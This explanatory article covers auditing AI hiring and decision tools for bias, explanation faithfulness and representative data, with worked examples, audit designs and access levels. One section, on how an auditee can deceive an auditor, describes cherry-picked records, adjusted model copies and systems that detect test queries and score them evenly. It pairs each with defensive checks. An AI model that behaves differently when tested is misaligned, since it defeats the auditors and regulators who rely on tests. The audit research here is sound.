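# Auditing AI systems for bias and explainability, and checking that their data are representative

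## What a bias and explainability audit examines

A bias and explainability audit is a documented examination of an AI system that makes or supports decisions about people. The auditor checks whether the system treats groups of people differently, and whether the explanations given for its decisions match the factors that actually determined those decisions. Employers, banks, hospitals and public agencies use such systems to sort applicants, borrowers, patients and claimants, and some laws now require audits of them. Much of the work is ordinary statistics, but the harder part is usually deciding, before any calculation, which people the system is for and what counts as a good outcome.

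### How an audit differs from a test or a risk assessment

An audit examines a system against stated questions or criteria, records the evidence and reports a conclusion. The auditee is the organisation whose system is audited. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) also requires that the auditors be separate from the team that built the system, though they may work for the same company, and that the result be used in a judgement that has consequences for the system.

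An audit covers more than ordinary model testing. A developer can test a model by running it on data it has not seen before and reporting that it is right 85% of the time. An auditor also establishes which people that figure covers, whether it holds for each group, and what figure would have been too low, and records enough detail for someone else to repeat the work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction for the safety of the most capable AI systems: an evaluation measures some property, a verification confirms a particular claim, and an audit is a systematic process that gives outsiders grounds to rely on the answer.

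A risk assessment tries to anticipate what could go wrong, including effects on society well outside the system, whereas a bias audit tests a hypothesis on a dataset or on the system itself. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) makes this distinction for online platforms. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) describes a risk assessment as producing something open-ended, such as a ranked list of risks, while an audit has to reach a determination that others can act on.

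People use the word "audit" loosely. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) reviewed 58 documents on AI audits that looked beyond the model to the system around it in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*. Over half did not specify who the auditor was, and fewer than 5% referred to an established standard. About two-thirds proposed a method without applying an existing one, so the figures probably reflect the research literature more than commercial auditing. They are still a good reason to check who carried out anything called an audit and what standard they used.

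### A tool that screens job applications

When a software company builds a tool that screens job applications and an employer uses it, the company is the provider and the employer is the deployer. One provider can have many deployers. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) analysed four million applications that one company, pymetrics, had scored for 156 employers. The provider may also buy parts of the tool from other vendors. The more it buys in, the harder it is to isolate the source of a bias, as *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) describes.

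The tool learned from old applications, each labelled with its outcome. In training, it found which inputs, such as years of experience or words in the CV, went with a good label. It now gives each new application a score between 0 and 1, passes those that score 0.5 or more to a recruiter, and screens out the rest.

A thousand people apply, of whom 600 are from group A, 300 from group B and 100 from group C. These are protected groups if they differ by ethnicity, sex or another characteristic on which the law restricts unequal treatment. The tool passes 240 people from A (40%), 90 from B (30%) and 30 from C (30%).

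### Where bias can enter

Bias here means an unwanted difference between groups caused by the system's data, design or use. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) lists six sources of bias, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists nine. An audit of the screening tool can cover most of these sources by checking five places.

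**Who is in the data.** If the old applications include only a few dozen people from group C, the tool has little data for learning what a good applicant from C looks like. A representative sample may not fix this. Suresh and Guttag point out that a model can be less reliable for a group that makes up 5% of the population even when the group also makes up 5% of the data, because the absolute number of cases is small. Sometimes a group is missing altogether. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited five years of records from Barcelona's public employment agency on behalf of the audit firm Eticas. People aged 55 and over were 15.6% of the city's labour force but were effectively absent from the records. The records did not show whether these people had never registered, whether searches or employers' requirements had excluded them, or whether someone had trimmed the dataset.

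An audit examines how past outcomes were labelled, because collecting more data may not fix a bias that comes from the labels. Suresh and Guttag illustrate this with a story of two engineers. One fixes a smile detector that misses women's smiles by collecting more pictures of women. The other collects more examples of women for a hiring model that gives women lower scores, but nothing changes because the labels are ratings by human assessors, and the new ratings reflect the same prejudice as the old ones.

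Labels can be odd in less obvious ways. Pymetrics used at least 50 of the employer's current staff in the role as examples of good applicants, and random profiles from its own database as examples of bad ones. A model trained this way learns to recognise resemblance to current staff, which may not be the same as ability.

Outcome data also exist only for people who reached the stage where the outcome is recorded. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) used a large firm's records to estimate whom a model trained on past interview results would have picked for interviews. The Black and Hispanic share of interviewees would have fallen from 9.4% to 4.2%. A second model, which gave extra credit to applicants it was uncertain about, would have raised the share to 24.3%. The paper estimates that both models' picks were more than twice as likely to be hired as the recruiters' picks,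 so the firm could have chosen better candidates without reducing the Black and Hispanic share.

Whether past prejudice passes into a hiring model depends on the label the model is trained to predict. If the label is the manager's decision to hire, the model reproduces the prejudice. If the label is performance after hiring, the effect can reverse. Suppose a manager prejudiced against Black applicants hires only the exceptional ones. The Black employees in the data then look unusually good, and the model favours Black applicants. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) derives this reversal mathematically. An auditor therefore has to find out exactly what the label recorded, and for whom.

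**An audit examines which inputs the tool uses.** *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of an employer that scores applicants on whether they attended a famous university. If few members of a racial group study at such universities, the input disadvantages that group without mentioning race. When the UK's data protection regulator audited suppliers of recruitment tools in 2023 and 2024, it found that some tools inferred gender and ethnicity from applicants' names, and some let recruiters filter out people with protected characteristics, according to Mondaq's *AI tools in recruitment key takeaways from the ICO report*.

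Removing suspicious inputs is often not enough to prevent bias. Pymetrics had applicants play online games that did not overtly reveal race, and it tried to remove bias from each model. But Bommasani and colleagues found that for 10.6% of the 772 positions with enough data, the models recommended Black applicants at less than four-fifths of the rate for the most favoured group, a gap too large to attribute to chance.

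An audit of the scores alone would miss the effect of the cut-off, which can change the gap between groups even when the model stays the same. Suppose many applicants from group B score just under 0.5. If the employer lowers the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.45, the tool might pass 270 people from A and 126 from B, or 45% and 42%, and the gap shrinks from ten percentage points to three. Deployers do divide scores differently. Some pymetrics clients wanted a plain recommendation, while others wanted three colour-coded bands or five tiers.

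An audit also examines how recruiters use the tool's scores, because many deployers assume that recruiters will catch its mistakes. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 528 people, who chose three of five candidates to interview in each of several rounds. They picked White and non-White candidates at equal rates when they had no recommendation or an even-handed one. When a simulated AI favoured one group, they favoured that group too, up to 90% of the time.

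*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) reports more encouraging evidence from a real recruitment platform. Recruiters who searched a CV database themselves produced lists that were fairer by gender than the AI-only lists, and more deliberation went with fairer results. Both studies fit the idea that human judgement may help when recruiters make their own choices, but much less once they have seen a recommendation. This is a guess, because the experiment was a simulation and the two studies looked at different characteristics. Even so, an auditor should check what recruiters actually do with the scores before giving any credit for human review.

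### Three questions that audits often mix

An audit may check whether the data are representative, whether decisions differ between groups, or whether the reasons given for decisions are accurate. Passing one of these checks is weak evidence that a system would pass the others. Data are representative if their make-up matches, within a stated tolerance, that of the people the system is for.

The Barcelona case shows that a representative candidate pool does not guarantee equal shortlisting rates or explainable decisions. Women made up 51.5% of the agency's candidates and 47.6% of the labour force, so the pool's gender balance was reasonably close to the city's. Women were also 49.8% of those hired. But for jobs in the middle salary band, the agency shortlisted 7.43% of women and 9.45% of men. Galdón-Clavell had no data on qualifications and a quarter of the records lacked gender, so the gap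 is a warning sign but doesn't prove discrimination. The agency could not have given accurate reasons for its decisions, because the company that supplied its search software did not disclose the matching and ranking logic, and the agency's own analysts did not record the keywords they chose.

A tool's explanations can be accurate or inaccurate regardless of how it performs on the rest of the audit. "We rejected you because your university is not on our list" might accurately describe an unfair rule. A tool could also pass every group at the same rate while telling applicants that their experience was too short, when a career break had actually lowered their scores.

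### The basic statistics

A false positive is an unsuitable applicant whom the tool passes, and a false negative is a suitable applicant whom it rejects. Suppose that 100 of the 300 applicants from group B are suitable, and that of the 90 the tool passes, 70 are suitable and 20 are not. That makes 20 false positives (10% of the 200 unsuitable applicants) and 30 false negatives (30% of the 100 suitable ones). The employer will probably discover the false positives at interview or on the job, but it will rarely discover the false negatives, because it never meets them.

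The tool passed 40% of group A and 30% of group B. The p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if the tool passed both groups at the same underlying rate. Here it is about 0.003, so luck is a poor explanation for the gap. The p-value is often misread as the probability that the tool is fair. A confidence interval gives a range of plausible sizes for the true gap, and the 95% interval here runs from 3.5 to 16.5 percentage points. If an auditor repeated the exercise many times on fresh applicants, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true gap.

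Group C has the same 30% pass rate and ten-point gap, but because it has only 100 applicants, the p-value is about 0.06 and the interval runs from roughly 0 to 20 points. Auditors conventionally treat p-values below 0.05 as significant, so a careless auditor would report a disparity for B but not for C, even though the tool may disadvantage both groups equally.

### Models people can read, and models explained afterwards

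Some models are built to be understandable. The provider could, for example, replace its tool with a points card that gives one point for each year of relevant experience, up to five, and three points for a certificate, with six points needed to pass. An applicant with two years of experience and a certificate would have five points. She could see why she failed and that one more year would have changed the result. Because the card is the model, an auditor does not need to check whether a separate explanation matches it.

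A large neural network offers nothing like this. Its provider typically runs a separate method afterwards, which might show that experience added 0.20 to a score and a career break took off 0.15. An explanation that assigns each input a contribution to the output is called a feature attribution. It comes from a second calculation about the model, and that calculation can be wrong. An auditor therefore has to test the explanation's faithfulness, which is how closely it matches what actually drives the output.

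The contrast between points cards and neural networks can be overstated. A points card with 400 lines is readable only in principle, and a simple card can depend on an opaque upstream model, such as one that classifies the experience on a CV as relevant or irrelevant. A card can also be unfair even when everyone understands its rules.

### From field experiments to algorithms

Auditing for discrimination is older than AI. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) recounts how American civic groups worked with researchers to document racial discrimination in the 1940s and 1950s, and how the US housing department sponsored large studies in the 1970s that sent people to look for homes and compared how they fared. Researchers later switched to matched written applications that differed only in a signal such as the applicant's name, which were cheaper to send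 in bulk. In the 2010s they applied the same approach to online systems. According to Head and Metaxa's lecture *AI Auditing*, Latanya Sweeney reported in 2013 that Google adverts were 25% more likely to suggest an arrest record for Black-sounding names than for white-sounding ones, and a year later Christian Sandvig and colleagues set out five designs for auditing online platforms. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021) reviewed 62 such studies. Social scientists had used "audit" to mean a controlled experiment on discrimination, but the term came to include studies of algorithms that only observe outcomes or inspect code.

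### The order of work

An auditor of the screening tool would work roughly as follows:

1. Settle the purpose of the audit, who carries it out, what access they get and which criteria apply.
2. Define the intended population, the people about whom the tool should make decisions.
3. Compare the provider's and deployer's data with that population.
4. Draw a sample of cases and establish, or estimate, which group each person belongs to.
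5. Measure how decisions and errors differ between groups, and try the tool on pairs of applications that differ only in a signal of group membership.
6. Test the explanations against the tool's behaviour.
7. Write the record and report the conclusion.

The order of the steps matters because most depend on earlier ones. An auditor can't judge whether 100 people from group C are too few before deciding whom the tool is for and how large a gap would matter. In Barcelona, Galdón-Clavell mapped all seven stages of the hiring process before calculating any ratios, and so knew to look at shortlisting as well as hiring.

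Auditors should also set the criteria before they see any results. With three groups, a choice of cut-offs and twenty types of job, someone who picks the comparison afterwards can nearly always find one that appears to show no bias.

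## Choosing the type of audit, the auditor and the access

An audit of the screening tool begins with three decisions: who carries it out, what they examine and what they may see. Each decision limits the others. An employee of the provider can usually read the code but has reasons to be lenient about a colleague's product. A journalist doesn't have those reasons but may have only rejected applicants' emails to work from.

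### Who audits and who pays

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) argues that internal auditors can find problems while the company can still change or abandon a product, whereas outsiders usually arrive after it has affected people. It also admits that internal auditors share an interest with the team they examine. *Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) points out that managers may ignore internal findings that threaten the business.

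A customer, here the employer, holds its own applicants' records and can write audit rights into its contract with the provider. But it sees only how the tool behaves with its own applicants. It also has conflicting motives, because it wants to know about a disparity that could get it sued, but a written finding could become evidence against it.

A hired outside firm is more independent, but the auditee usually pays it. Lam and colleagues say that little prevents such firms from making their audits easy to pass, and that companies can look for a lenient one, a practice known in finance as opinion shopping. A firm that adopts strict independence rules may lose clients. Lam and colleagues know this market first-hand, since they all work for BABL AI, a company that sells bias audits. Some laws set a minimum level of independence. New York City, for example, bars auditors who helped to build,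 distribute or use the tool. Other possible remedies include banning audit firms from selling the same client other services, making them liable for false assurance, and letting a government body choose the auditor. The last would probably do the most to prevent opinion shopping, because the auditee would no longer choose its auditor.

A regulator does not need a fee or the auditee's goodwill to carry out an audit, but it is usually limited by capacity. In 2021 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, reported in *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems in social media platforms* that regulators were gaining powers over online platforms with little agreement on what an inspection involved. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) write in *Access Denied* that data protection authorities may lack the resources for technical audits and typically investigate in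 other ways. The UK regulator has nonetheless audited recruitment suppliers.

Researchers and journalists can also audit a system without the auditee's permission. The auditee cannot soften their conclusions, but these auditors get the least access and the most legal trouble. For example, the campaign group AlgorithmWatch abandoned an investigation of Instagram's algorithms under pressure from Meta, the platform's owner.

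### What the auditor examines

Mökander and colleagues propose auditing large language models at three levels. The same levels work for a screening tool, particularly one built on another company's model.

A governance audit examines the organisation. For the screening tool, the auditor would ask who may change the cut-off of 0.5, whether anyone wrote down the reason for it, and who has to act if a disparity appears. These arrangements can matter a good deal. When researchers showed that commercial systems for guessing gender from photographs did worse on darker-skinned women, the companies quickly improved them, which suggests that poor risk management had been the obstacle. But Mökander and colleagues accept that governance audits reduce discrimination only indirectly.

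A model audit tests the underlying model before anyone adapts it to a particular use, so one audit can serve every company that builds on the model. The auditor might test how well the model handles unusual inputs, or whether it performs worse for some groups, but can't know which cut-off each employer using the model will choose.

An application audit examines the finished product in use, and is ideally repeated at intervals because the provider may update the model soon after an audit. Only this type of audit would reveal the ten-point gap between groups A and B. A bias audit of a hiring tool therefore needs to centre on an application audit, which governance work can usefully supplement but not adequately replace.

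### What the auditor can see

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor submits inputs and sees outputs. White-box access adds the model's internals, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its activations (the intermediate values it computes for each input). Grey-box access adds only some of these internals. Outside-the-box access covers surrounding material, such as training data, source code and the developer's own test results, but does not necessarily let the auditor run the model.

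They argue against relying on black-box access because nobody can try every possible input, so an auditor may miss a fault that affects unusual CVs. Queries can also reveal a failure without revealing its cause. With white-box access, an auditor could train a simple classifier to predict an applicant's group from the screening model's activations. If the classifier fails, that is fairly good evidence that the tool does not rely on group membership, even through a proxy. If it succeeds, the auditor still has to find out whether the score depends on that information.

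Companies worry that such access would leak trade secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors work on the company's premises under confidentiality agreements, or giving them a mock model on which to develop tests that the company then runs on the real one.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) takes the more modest position that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit, because it yields concrete evidence about the particular system. This is not quite right for a bias audit. Queries show how the tool treats applications that the auditor made up, not what happened to the 1,000 people who applied. To find that out, the auditor needs the employer's records, or counts from them, and doesn't need to run the tool. In 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights used only counts of right and wrong decisions about men and women to examine an algorithm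 for detecting childcare benefit fraud. According to Zaccour and colleagues, the analysis served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings against the government.

### Five designs for auditing online platforms

Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, set out five designs, most of which need no cooperation from the company:

- In a code audit, the researcher reads the algorithm. American Airlines had favoured its own flights in SABRE, its reservation system, and in 1984 a US regulator made such systems disclose how they ordered flights. Code can be hard to interpret even when it is public: expert programmers disagreed about what the published part of Reddit's ranking code did.
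- A non-invasive user audit collects what ordinary users have already seen. Volunteers might, for example, share their search queries and results. The researcher changes nothing, so it is difficult to isolate the cause of any difference.
- In a scraping audit, a program sends a site repeated requests and records the answers. A journalist at *The Atlantic* did this to Netflix and counted 76,897 micro-genres of film.
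- A sock puppet audit uses programs that pose as users. A *list of algorithm audits* includes a 2012 study by Mikians and colleagues that looked for price discrimination involving Google and Bing in this way.
- A crowdsourced audit uses real people as testers. Travellers on the website BiddingForTravel pooled their hotel bids on Priceline, and came to suspect that the "average bid" Priceline displayed was false.

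Sandvig and colleagues favoured crowdsourcing partly because they feared that automated access could be a crime under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, while a paid human using a site normally was probably safe. The US Supreme Court narrowed that law in 2021, so the argument is weaker now. For a hiring tool, scraping is rarely useful because the results aren't public. Sock puppets can work, but they waste recruiters' time on invented people.

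### SMACTR, a process for internal teams

Raji and colleagues, most of them then at Google, published one of the first full procedures for an internal audit. It predates the laws that now require bias audits, but later frameworks draw on it. Its stages are scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. The paper applies the process to two imaginary products, a photo booth that takes a picture when customers smile and a tool that screens reports of child abuse.

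1. Scoping: the auditors establish what the product is for and whom it might harm, with little contact with the system itself. They write an ethical review and a social impact assessment.
2. Mapping: they record who built what, interview the engineers, and begin a list of foreseeable failures. People whose expressions differ from the expected smile, including some autistic people, might be unable to trigger the photo booth.
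3. Artifact collection: they gather the documents that should already exist and check what is missing. These include a datasheet describing the training data and a model card describing the model's performance and proper uses. The datasheet for the smile detector shows a reasonable gender balance, but 78% of the people pictured are 45 or younger.
4. Testing: they try to provoke the failures on the list, then rank each risk by its likelihood and severity.
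5. Reflection: they compare the results with the company's stated principles, agree a plan of repairs with the engineers, and write a summary report backed by a file of all the evidence. The company might retrain the smile detector. It might cancel the child-abuse tool.

The process leaves open a central question, which is how much a model's performance can acceptably differ across groups. Raji and colleagues suggest that the field could develop thresholds like those in safety engineering, but they don't supply any.

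### The criterion audit

Lam and colleagues modelled their criterion audit on financial auditing, in which an outsider checks a company's accounts against published rules. The auditor checks whether a system meets a list of conditions derived from a law or standard, each specific enough to be judged on the evidence. For hiring tools, the auditee must define a "positive outcome" and justify the choice, since the disparities can be quite different depending on whether it means passing the screen, getting an interview or getting the job.

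The auditor first learns how the tool works, through a questionnaire or interviews. The auditee submits documents for each condition, and the auditor forms a provisional view from them. The auditor then checks whether the evidence is true, perhaps by reading communication logs or watching an employee repeat the bias calculation. Finally, the auditor publishes a verdict on each condition and an overall opinion, and the system receives a certificate stating the result.

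The conditions cover governance and risk assessment as well as numbers, because information from one part can change how the auditor should interpret another. For example, if the auditee notes in its risk assessment that recruiters mostly contact people on the first page of results, the auditor should ask whether the selection rates count everyone who passed or only those a recruiter was likely to see.

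In the version that Lam and colleagues apply to hiring tools, the auditee does the testing and the auditor verifies it. This is efficient for a company with hundreds of models, though they accept that direct testing by the auditor may be a better guard against rubber-stamping. A deeper weakness is that the audit's value depends on the law behind it. If the law only requires a company to calculate a disparity, a tool with a large disparity can still meet the requirement. AI auditing also has no widely accepted equivalent of the four standard opinions, each with a settled meaning, that financial auditors use.

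### When restricted data mislead an honest auditor

Auditees often offer less than their full records, citing privacy. Zaccour and colleagues tested how much this matters by simulating audits in which they already had a reliable answer for comparison. They used records of 25,835 people released on parole in the US state of Georgia and survey data on 221,702 people with low incomes in New York State. They trained one model to predict reoffending and another to predict public health insurance coverage, each on 70% of its dataset. They measured racial disparities on the remaining 30%, then degraded those audit data in various ways and measured the disparities again.

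Researchers compared three access scenarios. In scenario A, the auditor receives only counts of right and wrong predictions for each group. In scenario B, the auditor has individual records and either the model's predictions or a way to obtain them. In scenario C, the auditor has individual records but no predictions, and has to train a second model to imitate the first. The French group La Quadrature du Net did something similar to scenario C in 2023, when it reconstructed a welfare agency's fraud-detection model.

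Small samples were a problem in both scenarios with individual records. When the true gap between groups was seven percentage points, over 10% of samples of 1,000 people pointed to bias against the wrong group. For samples of 500 people, the share was 25%.

Missing inputs were harder to guard against. If the auditor had to run the model on records that lacked an important input, large disparities looked smaller than they were. Auditors often don't have the full list of inputs, so they may never notice that one is missing. Estimates also became less reliable when missing values were concentrated in one group. When 1% of the values for the most important inputs were missing for the disadvantaged group, only 72% of estimates in scenario B and 25% in scenario C fell within the range that complete data gave.

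Synthetic data, which are artificial records that a program generates to resemble real ones, did worst. Companies like them because no record belongs to a real person. Data from all four generators in the study understated disparities, and data from one, PrivBayes, made the model appear to treat people equally however biased it was.

Noisy counts worked much better. Under differential privacy, the data holder adds random noise to each published figure so that readers can't work out whether any one person is in the data. A parameter called epsilon sets the amount of noise. The method in this study shifts each count up or down by an average of 1/epsilon people, which is 2 people when epsilon is 0.5 and 20 when it is 0.05. For the screening tool, an error of 2 in group C's 30 passes would do little harm, but an error of 20 would make the figure useless. Zaccour and colleagues found that an epsilon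 of 0.05 could be enough with more than 5,000 records, but that 1,000 records needed about 0.5.

So an auditor who must choose between slightly noisy counts and a realistic-looking synthetic dataset should take the counts. The auditor will probably be able to detect a disparity from them, but not explain it. The study covered two American datasets and compared only two racial groups at a time, so its exact thresholds may not apply elsewhere. Still, it estimated that auditors need at least several hundred records per group, even with good data, so the screening tool's 100 applicants from group C may be too few.

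### How an auditee can deceive an auditor

*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) describes how a dishonest company can fool an auditor by choosing which cases go into the dataset it publishes as proof of fairness.

Suppose the employer hands over 500 of its 1,000 records: 300 from group A, 150 from B and 50 from C. It picks them so that 108, 54 and 18 of these people, respectively, passed. Every record is genuine, and the group shares and the overall pass rate of 36% match the full records. But each group in the sample also has a pass rate of 36%, so the sample doesn't show the ten-point gap in the full records.

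Rerunning the tool on those 500 applications would not expose the trick, because the outcomes are real. The auditor has to draw the sample at random from the complete log, and check that the log is complete against a figure that someone else holds, such as a job board's count of applications. Outside knowledge also helps. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* develops this idea, but describes designing audits that withstand advanced manipulation as an open problem.

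The provider could instead give the auditor an adjusted copy of the system, or recognise the auditor's test applications and score them more evenly. Casper and colleagues warn that developers who know the tests can change a model's output on them without fixing the underlying flaw. Black-box results are guaranteed to match how a system would behave in practice only if the auditor queries the system in use and that system processes test queries like any others, although *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* describes the guarantee without these conditions.

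To detect an adjusted copy, the auditor can take a random sample of past applications from the live log, run them through the supplied version and compare the scores. If the log gives an applicant 0.47 and the copy gives 0.56, the provider should explain the difference. Some models give slightly different answers each time, so the auditor should run each application more than once. This check requires recorded decisions and the ability to run the tool. To catch special treatment of test cases, the auditor can submit realistic applications through the ordinary application page, or inspect the code that is actually running. Companies can also manipulate explanations, which is one reason to test them separately.

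### The objection that audits protect companies

An audit can make a bad system look respectable. Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini warn in *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022) that claims that a product has been audited are hard to verify and may make bias and harm worse. A company can also take credit for sharing data while relying on its poor quality to hide disparities. Applicants, charities and journalists then have to prove harm, although they have the least money and access and may be unable to prove anything until the problem is severe.

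Mökander and colleagues reply that the limits of auditing are no reason not to use it alongside other safeguards. That is fair, but it doesn't address the unequal burden. Requiring organisations to justify withholding data would do more. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to undergo independent audits at least once a year and to justify withholding data from vetted researchers. Its access rules don't cover hiring tools or welfare systems, but Zaccour and colleagues see them as a possible model for such systems. Without similar rules, an audit's readers should ask who paid for it and who chose the data.

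### The least access for each question

The table assumes that the auditee is honest, except in the last two rows.

| Question about the screening tool | Least access that can answer it |
|---|---|
| Did it pass groups at different rates? | Counts of applications and passes for each group |
| Did it reject suitable people from one group more often? | Counts of right and wrong decisions for each group, based on some measure of who was suitable |
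| Does changing only the applicant's name change the score? | A way to submit test applications |
| Do the training data match the people the tool is for? | Counts for each group in the training data, and an account of how the provider collected them |
| Did recruiters follow the scores? | Individual records of scores and recruiters' decisions |
| Do the stated reasons match what drives the score? | Test applications with their explanations; model internals for stronger evidence |
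| What caused a gap between groups? | Training data and labels, the list of inputs, and a way to run the tool |
| Does the organisation act on the problems it finds? | Internal documents and interviews with staff |
| Did the auditee pick favourable records? | The complete log, and an outside figure to check it against |
| Is the version under audit the one in use? | A random sample of live records, and a way to run them through the supplied version |

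## Defining the intended population

Before an auditor can check whether the screening tool's data are representative, someone has to define the intended population. These are the people the tool is meant to make decisions about, in the place and period of its use. For example, 2,000 old applications for warehouse jobs in Dublin might represent next year's warehouse applicants there quite well, but they would represent nursing applicants poorly.

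Performance figures also depend on the population. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) discusses an app that supposedly detects melanoma, a skin cancer, with 99.8% accuracy. Melanoma is so rare that a program that always answered "no melanoma" could score about as well on the general population. If 10% of the patients at a skin clinic had melanoma, the same program would be 90% accurate there.

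Researchers often don't define the intended population. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, reviewed 140 papers that introduced datasets at two leading AI conferences in 2021 and found 12 that presented their data as representative without justification. They also cite a review of medical AI studies that used American patients, in which 71% of the studies drew patients from California, Massachusetts or New York, and 34 states contributed no patients.

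### Writing the population down

A population statement for the screening tool could begin, "Everyone who submits an application for one of the employer's twenty types of job at its Dublin sites, through its careers page or either of two job boards, between January and December 2027."

The word "submits" matters because the tool can drop applicants before it scores them. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical system in which software extracts information from each CV, converts it into numbers, scores it and then ranks the applicants for a recruiter. Extraction is difficult because people lay out their CVs in many different ways. If the software discards a CV it can't read, an audit of "scored applicants" would miss that applicant.

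The statement should also specify whether the population consists of people or applications, since one person may apply for five jobs. It should list any groups that bypass the tool, such as people referred by current employees.

The list of jobs matters because group C's 10% share is an average. It might be 20% for warehouse jobs and 4% for driving jobs, and a dataset with the right overall share could still contain almost no drivers from group C. The channel and the dates matter because the mix of applicants changes. For example, a new job board popular with students would make the applicants younger. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard consider it practically impossible to allow for every future change and recommend monitoring a system's performance once it is in use.

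The provider and the employer need separate statements of the intended population, because the provider's population is everyone who applies to any of its clients. Data that match this large group may not match applicants in Dublin.

### Where the reference figures come from

The reference distribution consists of the best available figures on the make-up of the intended population. No source covers exactly that population, so the auditor needs to know whom each source leaves out or wrongly includes.

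| Source | Advantage | Main errors |
|---|---|---|
| Census | Covers nearly everyone in an area, including people who never applied | Counts residents, not applicants; may be years old; its categories may differ from the employer's |
| Applicant records | Count the people about whom the tool decides | Omit people who were put off applying; reflect where the employer used to advertise |
| Customer records, such as a bank's | Detailed and up to date | Omit people whom the company refused or never reached |
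| Purpose-made survey | Can put the right questions to the right people | Costly; people who don't answer may differ from those who do |

Suppose group C makes up 14% of working-age residents in Dublin, 12% of residents qualified for these jobs and 10% of applicants. The 14% figure is a poor benchmark because it includes people who aren't qualified. The difference between 12% and 10% may be due to chance, or people in group C may prefer other employers, or something in the advert may put them off.

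An audit of the tool's decisions should use the 10% figure, because the tool can only decide about people who apply. But the auditor should report the 12% figure beside it. A tool that treats all applicants equally doesn't help people who never apply, and if the employer improves its advert, the tool will have to work for the people the new advert attracts. In Barcelona, a comparison with the city's labour force revealed the missing over-55s, which the agency's own records could not have shown.

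Even a survey sent to the right people can misrepresent the size of each group if some groups respond less often than others. Suppose the employer surveys its 1,000 applicants and gets answers from 60% of group A, 50% of group B and 30% of group C. It receives 360, 150 and 30 answers, so group C appears to be 5.6% of applicants instead of 10%. The employer could correct this by giving group C's answers more weight, but it would need to know each group's true share to choose the weights, and the survey was meant to find that out.

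Auditors should also check whether a dataset has already been filtered. The US census data that Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard used in their experiment included only people over 16 who worked at least an hour a week and had an income of at least $100 in the past year. Those filters are sensible for a study of income, but if the data were used as a reference for job applicants, they would leave out people who had been out of work all year.

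### Mirroring the population or covering every kind of case

In 1979 the statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller found that writers used "representative sample" in six ways. It could mean a miniature of the population, an unskewed sample, a set of typical cases, or a sample that covered all the population's variety. It could also be a placeholder for a sampling method the writer described later, or unsupported praise. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard found all six still in use. They recommend that dataset creators choose a meaning they can measure, and they see the main conflict for AI systems as between mirroring the population and covering its variety.

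A dataset mirrors the population if each group makes up the same share of both. It has coverage if it contains enough cases of every relevant kind, whatever their share. Of the 108 papers from one conference, 61% appealed to coverage and 14% to mirroring.

Suppose the provider has room for 2,000 applications in its training data. If the data match the population, 1,200 applications come from group A, 600 from B and 200 from C. Group C's 200 applications, spread across twenty types of job, come to about ten per type, and perhaps three or four of those have a good label. If the provider decides that the tool needs 500 applications from group C, it can collect 5,000 applications in the same proportions, or keep to 2,000 and let group C make up 25% of them. The second option is usually cheaper, but the data no longer match the population.

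Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard measured the drawbacks of each choice. They trained simple models to predict the incomes of people in California, using samples of 31,306 people drawn from a larger training set. One kind of sample matched the population by age, sex and race. Another favoured people with few others like them in the data, to cover unusual cases.

The coverage model's average squared error on other Californians was about 5% higher than the mirroring model's. But a measure of the gap between its predictions for White people and Native Americans, who were 0.9% of the California data, was about a third smaller. A smaller gap in predictions isn't necessarily an improvement, since actual incomes differ between groups, but a second measure that took actual incomes into account was also lower. When the researchers applied the models to the other 49 states and Puerto Rico, the coverage model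 did better in 41 of the 50 places.

The size of this trade-off depends on the method. A different way of sampling for coverage raised the error by only about 1%, but narrowed the gap in predictions much less. The models were also very simple, and a more flexible one might learn about a small group without getting worse for everyone else.

Sampling for variety doesn't guarantee more cases from a small group. The method that favours unusual cases will pick few extra people from group C if their CVs resemble everyone else's. The provider therefore has to count the groups directly.

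Shannon entropy, the usual summary measure of variety, has a similar weakness. It measures how even the groups' shares are, but a small group also needs an adequate number of cases. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard use this measure, which is −Σ sᵢ log sᵢ, where sᵢ is the share of group i. With natural logarithms, shares of 60%, 30% and 10% give 0.90, and three equal shares give the maximum of 1.10. A dataset of only three people, one from each group, also scores 1.10.

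Mirroring becomes harder with every characteristic the provider adds. If half of group C are women and a tenth of those women are over 55, a mirrored dataset of 2,000 applications contains ten women over 55 from group C. Because the provider can't match every combination of characteristics, it should decide in advance which ones matter for the tool.

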